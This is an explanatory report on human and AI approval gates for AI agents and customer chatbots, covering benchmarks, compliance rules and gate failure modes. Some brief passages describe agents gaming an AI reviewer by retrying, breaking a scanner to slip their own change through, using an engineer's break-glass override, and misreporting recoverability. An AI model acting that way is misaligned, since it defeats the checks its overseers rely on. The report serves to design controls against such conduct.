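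### Why a confidence score can mislead the rule

An AI's stated confidence in a reply can be used to estimate P(error) only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of replies with a score of 98% are right. Like the score from Meta's AI reviewer, stated confidence is only generated text and may not match how often the model is right.

*LoMASA* (2026) measured this with an AI assistant that helps prepare sales quotes. The probabilities the model internally assigned to its options differed from its accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while its stated confidence was off by 12.5 points. If the shop's AI claims 98% confidence and is overconfident by 12.5 points, its real error rate is 14.5%. The rule would then calculate an expected loss of £0.80 on a £40 error instead of £5.80, and it would send a reply that it should hold.

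A company can train a separate component to estimate whether an answer is right. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that such a component could release 62% of answers without review while keeping them 95% accurate. When another language model judged the answers instead, only 0.5% could be released at that accuracy, because it also gave top scores to some wrong answers.

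A threshold set by average accuracy can release individual answers that are much less reliable than the average. The component in that study released every answer with a score of 0.53 or more, and 5% of the released answers were wrong. If its scores are calibrated, an answer that scores 0.53 has a 47% chance of being wrong. If an error costs £40, the expected loss on that answer is £18.80, so the sending rule would hold it.

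*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a way to choose a threshold without trusting the scores. Experts judge the AI's work in a pilot, and a statistical test identifies which thresholds meet the company's quality standard. The test accounts for the chance that, when a company tries many thresholds, one looks good by luck. The company decides in advance how much risk of choosing a bad threshold it will accept.

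A threshold set in a pilot can become outdated when customers' questions change. If the shop hired a new courier after its pilot, for example, customers may start asking about problems that didn't come up in the pilot. Until it has new data, the shop should hold messages on unfamiliar subjects regardless of their score.

### Do AI agents follow company policy reliably?

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents in simulated customer conversations. The agent gets a set of rules and access to the records of an invented shop or airline, and a language model plays the customer. Software then compares the final records with the correct result, so an agent can't pass just by writing a convincing reply.

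Yao and colleagues also introduced a measure called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in every one of k attempts at the same task. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding on each of eight independent attempts, its chance of succeeding on all eight is 43%. The best agents in 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and their pass^8 on the shop's tasks was below 25%.

Scores on these tasks have risen a great deal since then. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best text-based models score about 85% on a single attempt, and that the best voice agents' scores rose from 30% to 67% between August 2025 and April 2026. Sierra created the benchmark and sells AI customer service agents. It also corrected some of the original tasks in *τ³-Bench*, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable.

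Newer tests are harder. Li and colleagues' tests cover 507 tasks, including refunds, insurance claims and hotel bookings, across five kinds of business. Each model tried each task 20 times.

| Model | Success on a single attempt | Tasks passed every time | Passed sometimes | Never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
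| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 perform almost equally well on a single attempt, but they would need different controls. Claude Opus 5 tends to pass a task every time or never, so a shop that used it could find the kinds of request it always fails and send them to a person. GPT-5.4 passes most tasks on some attempts and fails them on others, so a successful test is weaker evidence that it will handle the next customer correctly. The shop would have to check more of its work as it happens.

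On the retail tasks, the two best models failed in nearly 20% of attempts. A real shop's share of wrong replies may be lower, because many customers only want a delivery date, while the tasks often require several steps and a single incorrect record fails the whole attempt. Errors by the simulated customer may also have caused some failures, since AI judges found that about 6% of its later messages contained claims its script did not support. But the failure rate is far enough above the 2% in the worked example that a shop should measure its own error rate before it sends refund messages automatically.

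Sierra's *τ-knowledge* tests agents in an imaginary bank with 698 policy and product documents. In March 2026, the best model completed 25.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 9.3% on all four attempts. Success on a single attempt rose only to about 40% when the researchers gave the agent the right documents, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. By May, the best model had reached 37.4% on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four. A later ranking, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, has Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, so the leading model still fails nearly half of these tasks.

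Repeating one task also doesn't show whether an agent can handle every customer with a similar problem. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) therefore gave agents ten versions of each type of task, with different records and details. A shop could do the same by testing its AI on refunds for ten different orders, including one with two parcels and one paid for with a gift card.

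### Approving changes to the chatbot

A chatbot's behaviour depends on its prompt, the policy documents it can read and the model that writes its replies. A change to any of these can affect every customer, just as a change to code can. But a support manager who corrects a policy page may not realise that her edit also changes the live chatbot, and no merge gate will block it if the page is outside the code repository.

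If the shop decides to refund the whole £18 instead of £9, it has to change the policy page, the prompt and the £10 cap in the payment system together. If it changes only the page, the AI will promise £18 and the payment system will block the refund. The shop can put all three changes in one pull request, with the support team approving the policy and the payments team approving the cap.

Before the release, the shop runs the new version on past conversations for which people have agreed on the correct result. It should run each conversation several times, because an unreliable agent may pass once by luck. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum results before the tests begin and reporting each measure separately. In a combined score, better spelling might offset an unauthorised refund. With separate measures, the shop could accept a few clumsy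 sentences in 1,000 test runs but no payments above the cap.

A new model needs the same tests, even if it is better in general. Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* compared GPT-5.5 with two versions of GPT-5.6 on the same 711 business tasks, running each task five times. The newer versions did better on most public tests of AI agents, but their success rates on these tasks were 3.7 to 8.7 percentage points lower. They repeated actions or created extra records more often. In customer service, that could mean a second refund or a duplicate email.

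Toloka sells AI evaluation, so it benefits when companies test more. It also tested the two generations months apart and can't rule out a hidden change in how OpenAI ran the models. All 11 other upgrades it examined brought improvements, so a decline is unusual. But Li and colleagues' figures also show single-attempt success falling across OpenAI's models, from 65.4% for GPT-5.4 to 61.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra was far more consistent than the other two, though, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the company needs.

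The shop should use a fixed version of the model where the supplier offers one, so that customers get answers from the model it tested. When it changes versions, it can release the new one to 1% of conversations first and keep the old one ready. Unapproved replies drafted by the old version need a fresh check, because the policy may have changed while they waited. The rule that cancels approval of an outdated pull request serves the same purpose.

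### Messages to thousands of people

In a bulk message, one mistake can reach everyone at once. Suppose the shop has overcharged 40,000 islanders and wants to email each one an apology with the refund amount. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a mistake that affects every email and costs £40 per customer, the expected loss is £1,600. That justifies many hours of checking, whereas the same risk in a single reply would justify spending only four pence on checking.

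The shop should separate permission to draft from permission to send. The AI can write the email and prepare the list of recipients, but its account can't send anything. A person with permission to send approves a specific text and recipient list, and any later change to either cancels the approval, just as a new commit cancels the approval of a pull request.

Nobody can carefully read 40,000 individually written emails, so the AI should write one template with gaps for the name, order number and refund. After a person approves the wording, ordinary software fills the gaps. This way, the approver can concentrate on the template and a few unusual records.

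A test send to the shop's own staff shows how the email will look. It should include awkward cases, such as a customer with no first name, one with two orders and one whose refund is zero. Software should also compare the amount in every email with the matching order. Comparing only the totals would miss a common spreadsheet mistake in which one column shifts down a row and each customer gets the refund meant for someone else.

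The shop then sends the emails in stages. It might start with 400 randomly chosen customers, wait two hours and read their replies before it continues. If every email contains a £40 mistake, stopping after this first batch limits the cost to £16,000 instead of £1.6 million. The first batch should be random because an alphabetical or regional batch might leave out the customers whose records cause trouble.

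Finally, the software can hold each batch for 30 minutes after receiving the instruction to send it. During that time, a second person gets a copy and can cancel the batch. Like the waiting period at Meta, the delay helps only if somebody uses it to check, so the shop should schedule bulk messages for working hours. A warning about a dangerous product can't wait for all these stages, but the shop can approve and test a template for such warnings in advance.

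## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

The online shop can choose most of its gates, but outside rules govern some approvals, including those for card payment software, company accounts and investment advertising. If Copilot approves a pull request, GitHub may allow the merge even though the company is breaking one of these rules. Some rules require approval by a human, some require approval by someone other than the author, and some require only a record showing that the company's control worked. Few mention approval by AI, so companies have to judge from the wording whether it counts.

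### Card payments

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies by contract to businesses that handle card data. The current version, 4.0.1, dates from June 2024 and treats code review and approval as separate requirements.

PCI DSS requires companies to review the software they write or commission for security flaws before releasing it. According to WithPCI's *6.2.3.1 If manual code reviews are performed for bespoke and custom software*, a page on a website that reproduces the standard, a manual reviewer must know secure coding and be someone other than the "originating code author", and management must approve the change before release. "Management" can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the change, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*. A manual review can therefore involve three people, the author, the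 reviewer and the approver.

These conditions apply only to manual reviews. Another passage that WithPCI reproduces allows "manual or automated processes, or a combination of both". It neither mentions nor excludes language models, so an AI review of the shop's refund function could meet this requirement. The shop would have to describe the process in its written procedures and keep the results, because assessors examine both.

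Even with an AI review, the shop needs documented approval by "authorized parties" under the standard's rules on changes to live systems. The accompanying guidance, also on WithPCI, recommends approval by "individuals with the appropriate authority and knowledge". Guidance explains a requirement without adding to it, so the standard leaves some room for approval by software. But "individuals" suggests that the approver is meant to be a person. It is safer to have the AI look for security flaws and a named person on the payments team approve the release.

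*Code Reviews*, a December 2022 article by the security company SecurityMetrics, lists "automated tooling" among the possible reviewers other than the code's author. However, the article discusses an older version of the requirement, and it is one company's interpretation rather than a ruling by the standard's publisher.

The standard also doesn't specify who the author is when an agent writes the code. If the agent is the author, the engineer who assigned the task could be the independent reviewer, but she would be checking her own instructions. To keep duties separate, the shop should ask a colleague to review the code instead.

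### SOC 2 and Intercom's auditor

A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for one before they buy software. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria. Under the change management criterion, a company should authorise, test, approve and document its changes. The criterion doesn't require a human approver or a set number of reviewers.

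The company describes its own controls. The auditor judges whether they are suitable and, in the more demanding type of report, whether they worked throughout a period such as six months. If the shop has written that a second engineer approves every change, a change that only Copilot approved violates that control, even if the code is perfect. The shop should therefore rewrite its description before it turns on AI approval. It might write that software approves low-risk changes under written criteria and a person approves the rest. The auditor can then test whether the shop follows those criteria.

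Good records make that test more reliable. Suppose 2% of the shop's 10,000 changes lacked a required approval. An auditor who examines 25 changes at random has about a 60% chance of missing all of them. If the shop labels each change with its approver, the auditor can search all 10,000 for missing approvals.

Intercom says it built its approval system with audits in mind. It labels every AI-approved pull request and records the review comments, the decision, the test results and the merge. The company also says it consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding the system, to confirm that the process and its evidence met the requirements of several frameworks, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 (information security) and ISO 42001 (AI management).

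This is Intercom's account, and it doesn't quote Schellman. It is plausible, since SOC 2 lets the company choose who approves changes. Intercom argues that an auditor expects the same evidence whoever approved the change: "The 'who' may change, but the 'what' doesn't." That is reasonable for a rule that requires only evidence that a control worked, but not for one that specifies who must approve. Intercom's list doesn't include PCI DSS or the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though it ends with "among others".

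Complete records also don't show that the reviews are good. An AI system that approved every change could leave a complete log. An auditor should therefore ask how the company measures the faults its AI reviewer misses.

### Software that feeds the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies to companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. Managers must assess their company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor gives a separate opinion. The Act doesn't mention code review, but software calculates many of the figures in a company's accounts. If the shop were listed in New York, a fault in its refund function could misstate its revenue as well as overpay customers. Auditors therefore check who can change such software, who approves the changes, and whether developers can release their own work without anyone else's agreement.

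The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets management choose the controls, so it doesn't forbid AI approval. But the controls must give reasonable assurance of preventing or detecting errors large enough to mislead investors. Under AS 2201, the American standard for auditing these controls, auditors should consider whether the person performing a control has the authority and competence to do it well. That wording implies a human approver. A company that used an AI system instead would have to show through test results that the system is competent.

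Testing an AI approver is harder than testing ordinary software. A rule that blocks refunds above £10 gives the same result every time, so an auditor can rely on a few tests as long as nobody has altered the rule. A language model can make different decisions on the same request, so an auditor would probably want to test it more often, and again whenever the model changes.

Meta chose to keep code that falls under the Act out of RADAR, but that doesn't prove that the law requires human approval. Excluding this code is still sensible for most companies, because the code that affects the accounts is usually a small part of the total, and a company has to tell investors if its controls have a serious weakness.

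### Two humans under SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard that helps software users check how a program was made. Its source track, which covers writing and approving code, has the clearest rule on AI approval. Level 4, the highest, requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change to a protected branch. SLSA's *Source* defines a trusted person as "a human who is authorized by the organization to propose and approve changes", so Copilot's approval can't count as one of the two.

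A change can meet this requirement if one trusted person submits it and another reviews it, or if two trusted people review it. When an agent submits the change from its own account, only the second option is possible, so two trusted people must review it. The standard doesn't prevent the engineer who assigned the task from being one of them. But GitHub wouldn't count her approval, so if a team sets GitHub to require two approvals and turns off Copilot's approvals, two of her colleagues would need to approve the change.

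The standard lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy such as two-party review. One example is Dependabot, which updates outside software that a project uses. The robot's identity and code must be protected from influence by any one person. The standard doesn't specify whether a coding agent could qualify. One engineer can steer an agent with a prompt without touching its code, so exempting it would weaken Level 4's intended protection against changes by one person. An exemption is easier to justify for an agent that follows only fixed instructions approved by a second person.

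A company that relies on AI approval might still reach Level 3, which requires it to enforce and document controls of its own choosing and record them with each version of the code. If it adds code while a control is off, it can claim to have applied that control continuously only from a later version.

### Messages from American brokers

The rules described so far apply to software. Most companies can send an ordinary refund reply without anyone's approval, though they may be liable for its content, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's answer. Financial firms face stricter rules. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates brokers' messages.

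Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, the required check depends mainly on the number of recipients. A written message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days is a retail communication, and a registered principal (a supervisor with the appropriate FINRA registration) must approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which firms must supervise. They must also train their staff, but don't need to approve every message in advance.

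Some retail communications are exempt from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. A broker therefore doesn't need a principal's approval to tell 10,000 customers how a retirement account works, but it still has to supervise the message. It also has to record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it, even if AI wrote the text.

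An AI system can check a draft for a principal, but it can't serve as the principal. FINRA's rule doesn't expressly prohibit AI approval, but effectively does so by requiring a registered principal. FINRA's FAQ lists the registrations that qualify a principal to approve certain investment material, and people obtain these by passing examinations.

FINRA guidance from May 2024 says that a chatbot's messages may be correspondence or retail communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them. If a broker's chatbot recommends the same fund in the same words to 26 customers in a month, the first 25 messages look like correspondence, but the 26th may turn the text into a retail communication that a principal should have approved before anyone received it. The guidance doesn't cover whether the same recommendation in different words counts as one communication. A cautious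 broker could have a principal approve standard product descriptions in advance, as the shop's lawyer does with paragraphs about rights.

FINRA's more recent guidance leaves firms free to choose how they supervise AI. FINRA's *GenAI*, from December 2025, suggests that firms consider logging prompts and answers, recording which model version they used, and having people review the output. For agents, it suggests deciding where a human should oversee their actions. These suggestions support rules that apply to any technology. A FINRA notice from June 2024 says that firms using AI to review correspondence should address the governance of the technology in their policies.

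### FINRA's plan to relax prior approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, proposes dropping the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications in advance. Each firm would decide which categories need prior approval, considering factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message makes a recommendation, the preparer's qualifications, and how the firm will distribute the message. A principal would still have to review research reports for retail investors before use.

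FINRA gives the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason for the change. Firms could use AI tools to help supervise messages if they vet, test and monitor the tools. They would also have to keep evidence that their procedures worked. For AI-generated messages, a firm could consider the experience of the people who validate or supervise the tool. People could then focus on the system and its rules instead of each low-risk message, as Meta's engineers do when they vet a codemod once and let RADAR approve its changes.

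FINRA requires a principal to approve retail communications before firms file them, but its data show that many faults still get through. From 2023 to 2025, its staff reviewed 172,898 retail communications that firms had to file after first use and found that 10% did not fully comply with the rules. Of the 4,501 that firms had to file before first use, 24% did not comply. For firms in their first year of membership, the share was about 69%.

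These figures include technical breaches, so a faulty communication may not have misled anyone. They also leave out bad drafts that principals stopped, so they don't show how much worse the results would be without prior approval. The high rate among new members suggests that a firm's experience matters, and the plan would extend FINRA's own review of many of their communications.

FINRA expects no material loss of investor protection, because its standards for what firms may say would stay the same. *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* (Corso, 2026) reports that state regulators have urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI and social media more closely. FINRA is right that firms would remain responsible for misleading messages, but an investor could act on one before anyone corrects it.

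The comment period ended on 11 September 2026, and brokers must follow the existing rule until a change takes effect. On 15 October, the SEC approved an amendment that lets brokers include certain performance projections in their communications, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*. That amendment doesn't relax the existing rule.

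### Financial promotions in the United Kingdom

British law controls which firms can approve an investment advertisement, but not which employee gives the approval. Section 21 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 generally bars businesses from inviting or inducing people to invest unless an authorised person communicates the promotion or approves its content. An authorised person is usually a firm with permission from a financial regulator. Since February 2024, an authorised firm has also needed specific permission to approve promotions for unauthorised businesses, with some exceptions.

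An AI system can't be an authorised person, so a property company can't use one to approve its own advertisement for an investment scheme. Section 21 doesn't specify whether a human at an authorised firm must read each promotion, but the firm remains responsible for making its promotions clear, fair and not misleading. It could let software check routine promotions if it can show that this is an adequate way to meet its duties.

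The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also doesn't allow a firm to approve promotions that an unauthorised business will make in an interactive dialogue, such as a telephone call. If a chat with an AI system counts as such a dialogue, the property company couldn't get approval for what its chatbot says about the scheme. It could still publish a fixed advertisement that an authorised firm had approved.

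### Telling customers that they are dealing with AI

The European Union's AI Act mostly requires disclosure of AI-written messages, not approval. The disclosure duties, in Article 50, took effect on 2 August 2026. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July, postponed other parts but kept this date. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says the duties apply whatever the system's risk class.

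Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably attentive person. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. If the shop sold to customers in Ireland and built its own chatbot, it would be the provider and would have to include the notice. Cursor's support system signed its email "Sam", a name that would not by itself tell a customer that the writer was an AI.

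Approval mode may affect whether this duty applies. When software sends the AI's reply automatically, the customer is clearly dealing with an AI system. In draft mode, the customer is arguably dealing with the worker who approves the reply. That argument is weak if the worker approves every draft within a second, so a company that uses AI heavily would do better to tell customers about the AI anyway.

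Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin. The amendments changed the date for this duty to 2 December 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). Article 50 also covers deepfakes and systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains.

Human review matters most for published text. A company that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. It doesn't have to if the text has gone through "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Naming a responsible editor isn't enough if nobody has checked the text.

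If the shop uses AI to write a public warning about a heater that can catch fire, it can publish the text without the label as long as an employee reviews the warning and the shop accepts editorial responsibility. An AI reviewer's approval would not be human review, and treating it as editorial control would be risky. The shop should record who reviewed which version. A private reply about one customer's refund is not published, so the shop doesn't need this exception for it. The exception doesn't remove the duty to tell customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

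### Human oversight applies only to high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants, assess whether people can repay a loan, or act as safety components in certain products. An ordinary coding agent or refund chatbot is usually not high-risk, but an AI system that decides which of the shop's customers can pay in instalments might be.

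Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. It doesn't generally require a person to approve every output before it takes effect, but for certain systems that identify people by biometric data, two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

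These duties don't apply yet. The July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as loan assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026) advises companies to keep preparing. A company that builds a high-risk system now should include a way for people to intervene, because adding one later may mean redesigning the system.

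### Comparing the rules

In the table, "not addressed" means that the rule neither expressly allows nor forbids approval by AI.

| Rule | What it covers | Who must approve | Is AI approval addressed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS 4.0.1: code review | Custom software in card payment systems | For manual reviews, someone other than the author, plus management | The standard allows automated review but doesn't mention AI |
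| PCI DSS 4.0.1: change control | Changes to live systems in the card environment | "Authorized parties"; the guidance refers to individuals | Not addressed |
| SOC 2 | Controls that protect customers' data | Whoever the company's own controls specify | Not addressed |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Controls over financial reporting | The Act names no approver for code; management chooses the controls | Not addressed |
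| SLSA source track, Level 4 | Changes to protected branches | Two authorised humans | AI can't be one of the two; trusted robots may get an exemption |
| FINRA Rule 2210: retail communications | Messages to more than 25 retail investors in 30 days | A registered principal before use, with exceptions | Not addressed, but AI can't be a registered principal |
| FINRA Rule 2210: correspondence | Messages to 25 or fewer retail investors in 30 days | No prior approval of every message; the firm must supervise | FINRA's guidance anticipates review by AI |
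| UK Financial Services and Markets Act, section 21 | Invitations and inducements to invest | An authorised person, usually a firm, must communicate or approve them | Not addressed, but AI can't be an authorised person |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: chatbots | AI systems that interact directly with people | Nobody; the system must disclose that it is an AI | Approval doesn't remove the duty |
| EU AI Act, Article 50: published text | AI-written text on matters of public interest | Nobody if the text carries a label; otherwise, human review or editorial control plus editorial responsibility | AI approval is not human review |
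| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | People must be able to oversee the system, but usually needn't approve each output | AI can't replace the human oversight |

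## What happens when a gate blocks, times out or lets an error through?

A gate can approve an item, reject it, escalate it, or return no decision. Companies can easily forget to plan for the last outcome because nobody chooses it. If a reviewer is on holiday or a scanner crashes, the item either waits or goes through unchecked.

A rejection is more useful when it comes with reasons, because an AI agent can act on them in seconds. OpenAI's AI reviewer can reject actions proposed by Codex and explain why. Inside the company, Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of these rejections. OpenAI stops the task after repeated rejections, to make it harder for Codex to game the reviewer. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful action 5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 20 versions has about a 64% chance of getting one through.

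When Customer.io's AI reviewer escalates a change instead of approving it, Bates explains, the change may be too complex to approve on the evidence the reviewer has. The system approves over 60% of pull requests, and counting the rest as rejections would overstate how often it finds fault.

### When nobody answers

When a gate gets no answer, it fails closed if it blocks the item and fails open if it lets the item through. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes rules that can require human approval when a security scan finds a problem. These rules fail closed by default, so if GitLab can't evaluate a rule, someone has to approve the change. If a team chooses to fail open instead, a scanner that is missing or gives no results no longer counts as a violation, according to GitLab's *Merge request approval policies fail open/closed UI elements*. GitLab's *Toggle merge request approval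 policies to fail open or fail closed* presents this option as a way to ease teams into new controls.

A gate that fails open lets a change through when the scanner crashes, as if the scan had found no problems. An agent that breaks the scanner's settings while tidying up files could therefore remove the check on its own change. Failing open may suit the first weeks of a new scanner, but not the online shop's payment code.

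Failing closed can be costly when the change is an urgent security fix. Suppose each hour that the shop leaves a security hole open costs £1,000 in expected theft, and an unreviewed fix has a 5% chance of breaking the checkout, which would cost £20,000. Skipping the review then has an expected cost of £1,000, so even a perfect review is worth waiting at most an hour for. If the only reviewer is asleep for eight hours, the delay costs £8,000. The gate should call a second reviewer within minutes.

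But a team in a hurry should keep its other protections. In December 2025, Cloudflare was protecting customers against a critical flaw in React, software for building websites. As part of this work, it began raising the limit on how much of each web request its firewall holds in memory for inspection, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. It made this change through its gradual deployment system. Engineers also switched off an internal testing tool, and Cyber Daily reports that this second change reached the whole network at once and triggered a bug in older software.

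Cloudflare reversed the change after 25 minutes. By then, its network had failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it (Cloudflare, 2025). The company responded with a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", meant to stop one mistake from causing a major outage. An emergency may justify skipping a reviewer who can't be reached, but releasing to a small share of customers first takes only minutes and limits the damage if the fix is faulty.

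Leaving some messages unanswered is dangerous. Suppose a customer writes at 11 p.m. that a heater she bought from the shop is smoking. The AI drafts a reply, and the gate holds the draft because it concerns safety. If the gate fails closed, she gets no reply and may leave the heater on. If it fails open, she gets an unchecked reply that might tell her to try another socket.

The shop can avoid both outcomes with a reply that a person has approved in advance. It would tell her to switch off the heater if she can do so safely, to get out and call the fire service if there are flames, and to expect a call from the shop. Software can send this reply at once and also alert the manager responsible for product safety, who can stop sales of the heater.

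A deadline is safest when missing it triggers the less harmful action. Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’*, citing a letter that Reuters reviewed, describes such a rule for severe alerts about the behaviour of OpenAI's models. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, and OpenAI wants its monitors to eventually shut down the most serious cases automatically.

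### Who gets the item, and by when

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Autonomous actions are low-risk and reversible, so the agent takes them on its own. Notify actions are medium-risk and go ahead while an operator is told. Approve actions are high-risk or irreversible and need a person's explicit agreement. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers in software that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on.

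Taken literally, the rule about irreversible actions would require approval for every customer message, since none can be unsent. The shop should also consider how much harm a message could do, and let a reply about a delivery date go out automatically. The notify tier and RADAR's waiting period help only if someone is watching.

AWS warns that without clear criteria for escalation, some high-risk actions go ahead unreviewed while harmless ones wait in a queue. It also warns that without a deadline and a fallback, an agent can wait forever for an absent reviewer. It advises passing the item to a second reviewer or using a safe default. AWS sells the software it recommends and offers no measurements of how well its method works, but the warnings are sensible whichever product a company uses.

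The table applies this advice to four invented cases at the shop.

| Trigger | Who receives it | Evidence they see | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change to payment code | The payments owner, then another payments engineer | The request, the changed lines and independent test results | One working day | The change stays unmerged |
| An urgent security fix | The on-call reviewer, then the head of engineering | The same, plus the affected systems and a way to revert | Ten minutes each | Engineers switch off the affected feature, or override the gate if they can't |
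| A refund above £10 | A support supervisor, then the duty manager | The conversation, the order and the current policy | Two hours | The customer learns when to expect a decision |
| A report of fire, smoke or injury | The product safety manager, then the duty manager | The customer's own words, the product and similar reports | 15 minutes | Sales of the product pause; the safety reply has already gone out |

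AWS also suggests showing reviewers the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and a history of what the agent has done. The history should come from the system's records because the agent's account can be wrong. Lemkin's Replit agent, for example, was wrong about whether he could restore his data. A reviewer who reads a fluent explanation first may not check it against the facts.

A deadline also requires enough staff to meet it. If a supervisor receives 30 refund requests an hour and can decide only 20, the queue grows by ten every hour until most requests miss the deadline. The shop then normally handles large refunds through the fallback. AWS recommends monitoring queue length, which would reveal the problem on the first morning.

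### Breaking the glass at Cloudflare

A break-glass override is a logged emergency permission to bypass a gate. Cloudflare's AI reviewer blocks a merge when it finds a critical fault or a risk to the live product. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the merge request whatever the AI found, and Cloudflare records the override. The system checks for the comment before it starts a review, so the override still works when the AI service is down.

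Engineers used the override 288 times between 10 March and 9 April 2026. The 0.6% rate mentioned earlier is a share of all merge requests, most of which probably had no block to override. The AI reviewers made 7,425 critical findings in that period, and one is enough to block a merge. If each finding had blocked a different request, and every override had answered one of those blocks, engineers would have overridden about 4% of the blocks. The true share could be higher, because one request can have several critical findings and the reviewers repeat unresolved ones. It could also be lower, because some overrides may have been for outages rather than blocks.

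Cloudflare also keeps blocks rare by favouring approval. A single warning in an otherwise clean change produces a comment, but several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk make the system withdraw its earlier approval. A stricter reviewer would probably cause more overrides even if it were just as accurate.

If the shop copies this arrangement, its log should record who used the override, when, why, and which finding they bypassed. A colleague should review the change the next working day. The override should lift only the AI's block, leaving the tests and the staged release in place. The shop also has to prevent agents from using the override, since an agent working through an engineer's account could type the two words too.

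### From advice to enforcement

Engineers will need fewer overrides if they have time to get used to a rule before it can block them. Reimann's *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI* describes how the company gives them that time. Any employee with relevant knowledge can propose a standard. After several rounds of comment, the person responsible for that area of engineering approves it, and the AI reviewer can then start flagging violations, but only as advice.

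The reviewer can act on a violation only after Cloudflare promotes the standard from "approved" to "enforced", and only if the requirement is marked MUST. Requirements marked SHOULD are advice. The reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge, depending on how serious the violation is. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Turns Engineering Standards into an AI-Enforced Control System* (2026) contrasts this with the passive documentation that companies usually rely on.

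Reimann reports close to 230,000 flagged violations, and the reviewer withheld approval over almost 16,000 (7%) of them. He calls these blocked merges in his introduction, but the number of merges stopped may be lower, because withholding approval does not always block a merge and one merge request can break several rules. The figures also don't show how many violations were flagged correctly.

The advisory stage lets a company find bad rules before enforcing them. If engineers have good reasons to ignore 40% of the warnings about one rule, the company should rewrite it. Cloudflare gives each rule a permanent identifier, so it can track the rule across systems and handle exceptions to it. It also puts rules that ordinary software can check into a faster tool, which shows engineers a violation within milliseconds, before they submit the change.

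### Handing a customer to a person

The shop's AI should transfer a customer to staff as soon as one of the triggers described earlier appears, such as hardship, a repeated complaint or a request for a person. It should also do so if the customer reports danger or it can't find text to support an answer. Waiting for several failed attempts saves some staff time, but by then the customer may be angry and the AI may have promised something.

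The worker who takes over needs to see the whole conversation, the order, whether the customer has logged in, the reason for the transfer, and any payments the AI has made. A short summary saves time, but an AI that wrongly told a customer she had missed a deadline may repeat that as fact in its summary. The worker should be able to see the original messages and the policy beside the summary. An Air Canada employee who had seen the chatbot's answer to Moffatt might have corrected it before the flight.

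The results from *Helping Customers in Distress* and from Taobao show how often an AI system recognised that a customer needed a person, or how often a worker took over. They don't show whether the transfer succeeded, which also requires someone to answer and understand the problem.

Small failures at each step add up. Suppose the shop's AI recognises 92% of the customers who need a person, 90% of those reach someone before they give up, and the worker gets the right information in 90% of those cases. Then only about 75% of the customers who need a person get a proper transfer. The shop can measure these steps by reading a sample of conversations that stayed with the AI, counting transfers that end without a human reply, and asking workers how often customers had to repeat themselves.

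A transfer at night may reach nobody. The AI should then tell the customer when a person will reply and give her another way to get help if the matter is urgent. It should not say "I'm connecting you now" if the office is closed, because that would be a false promise.

### Repairing code and data

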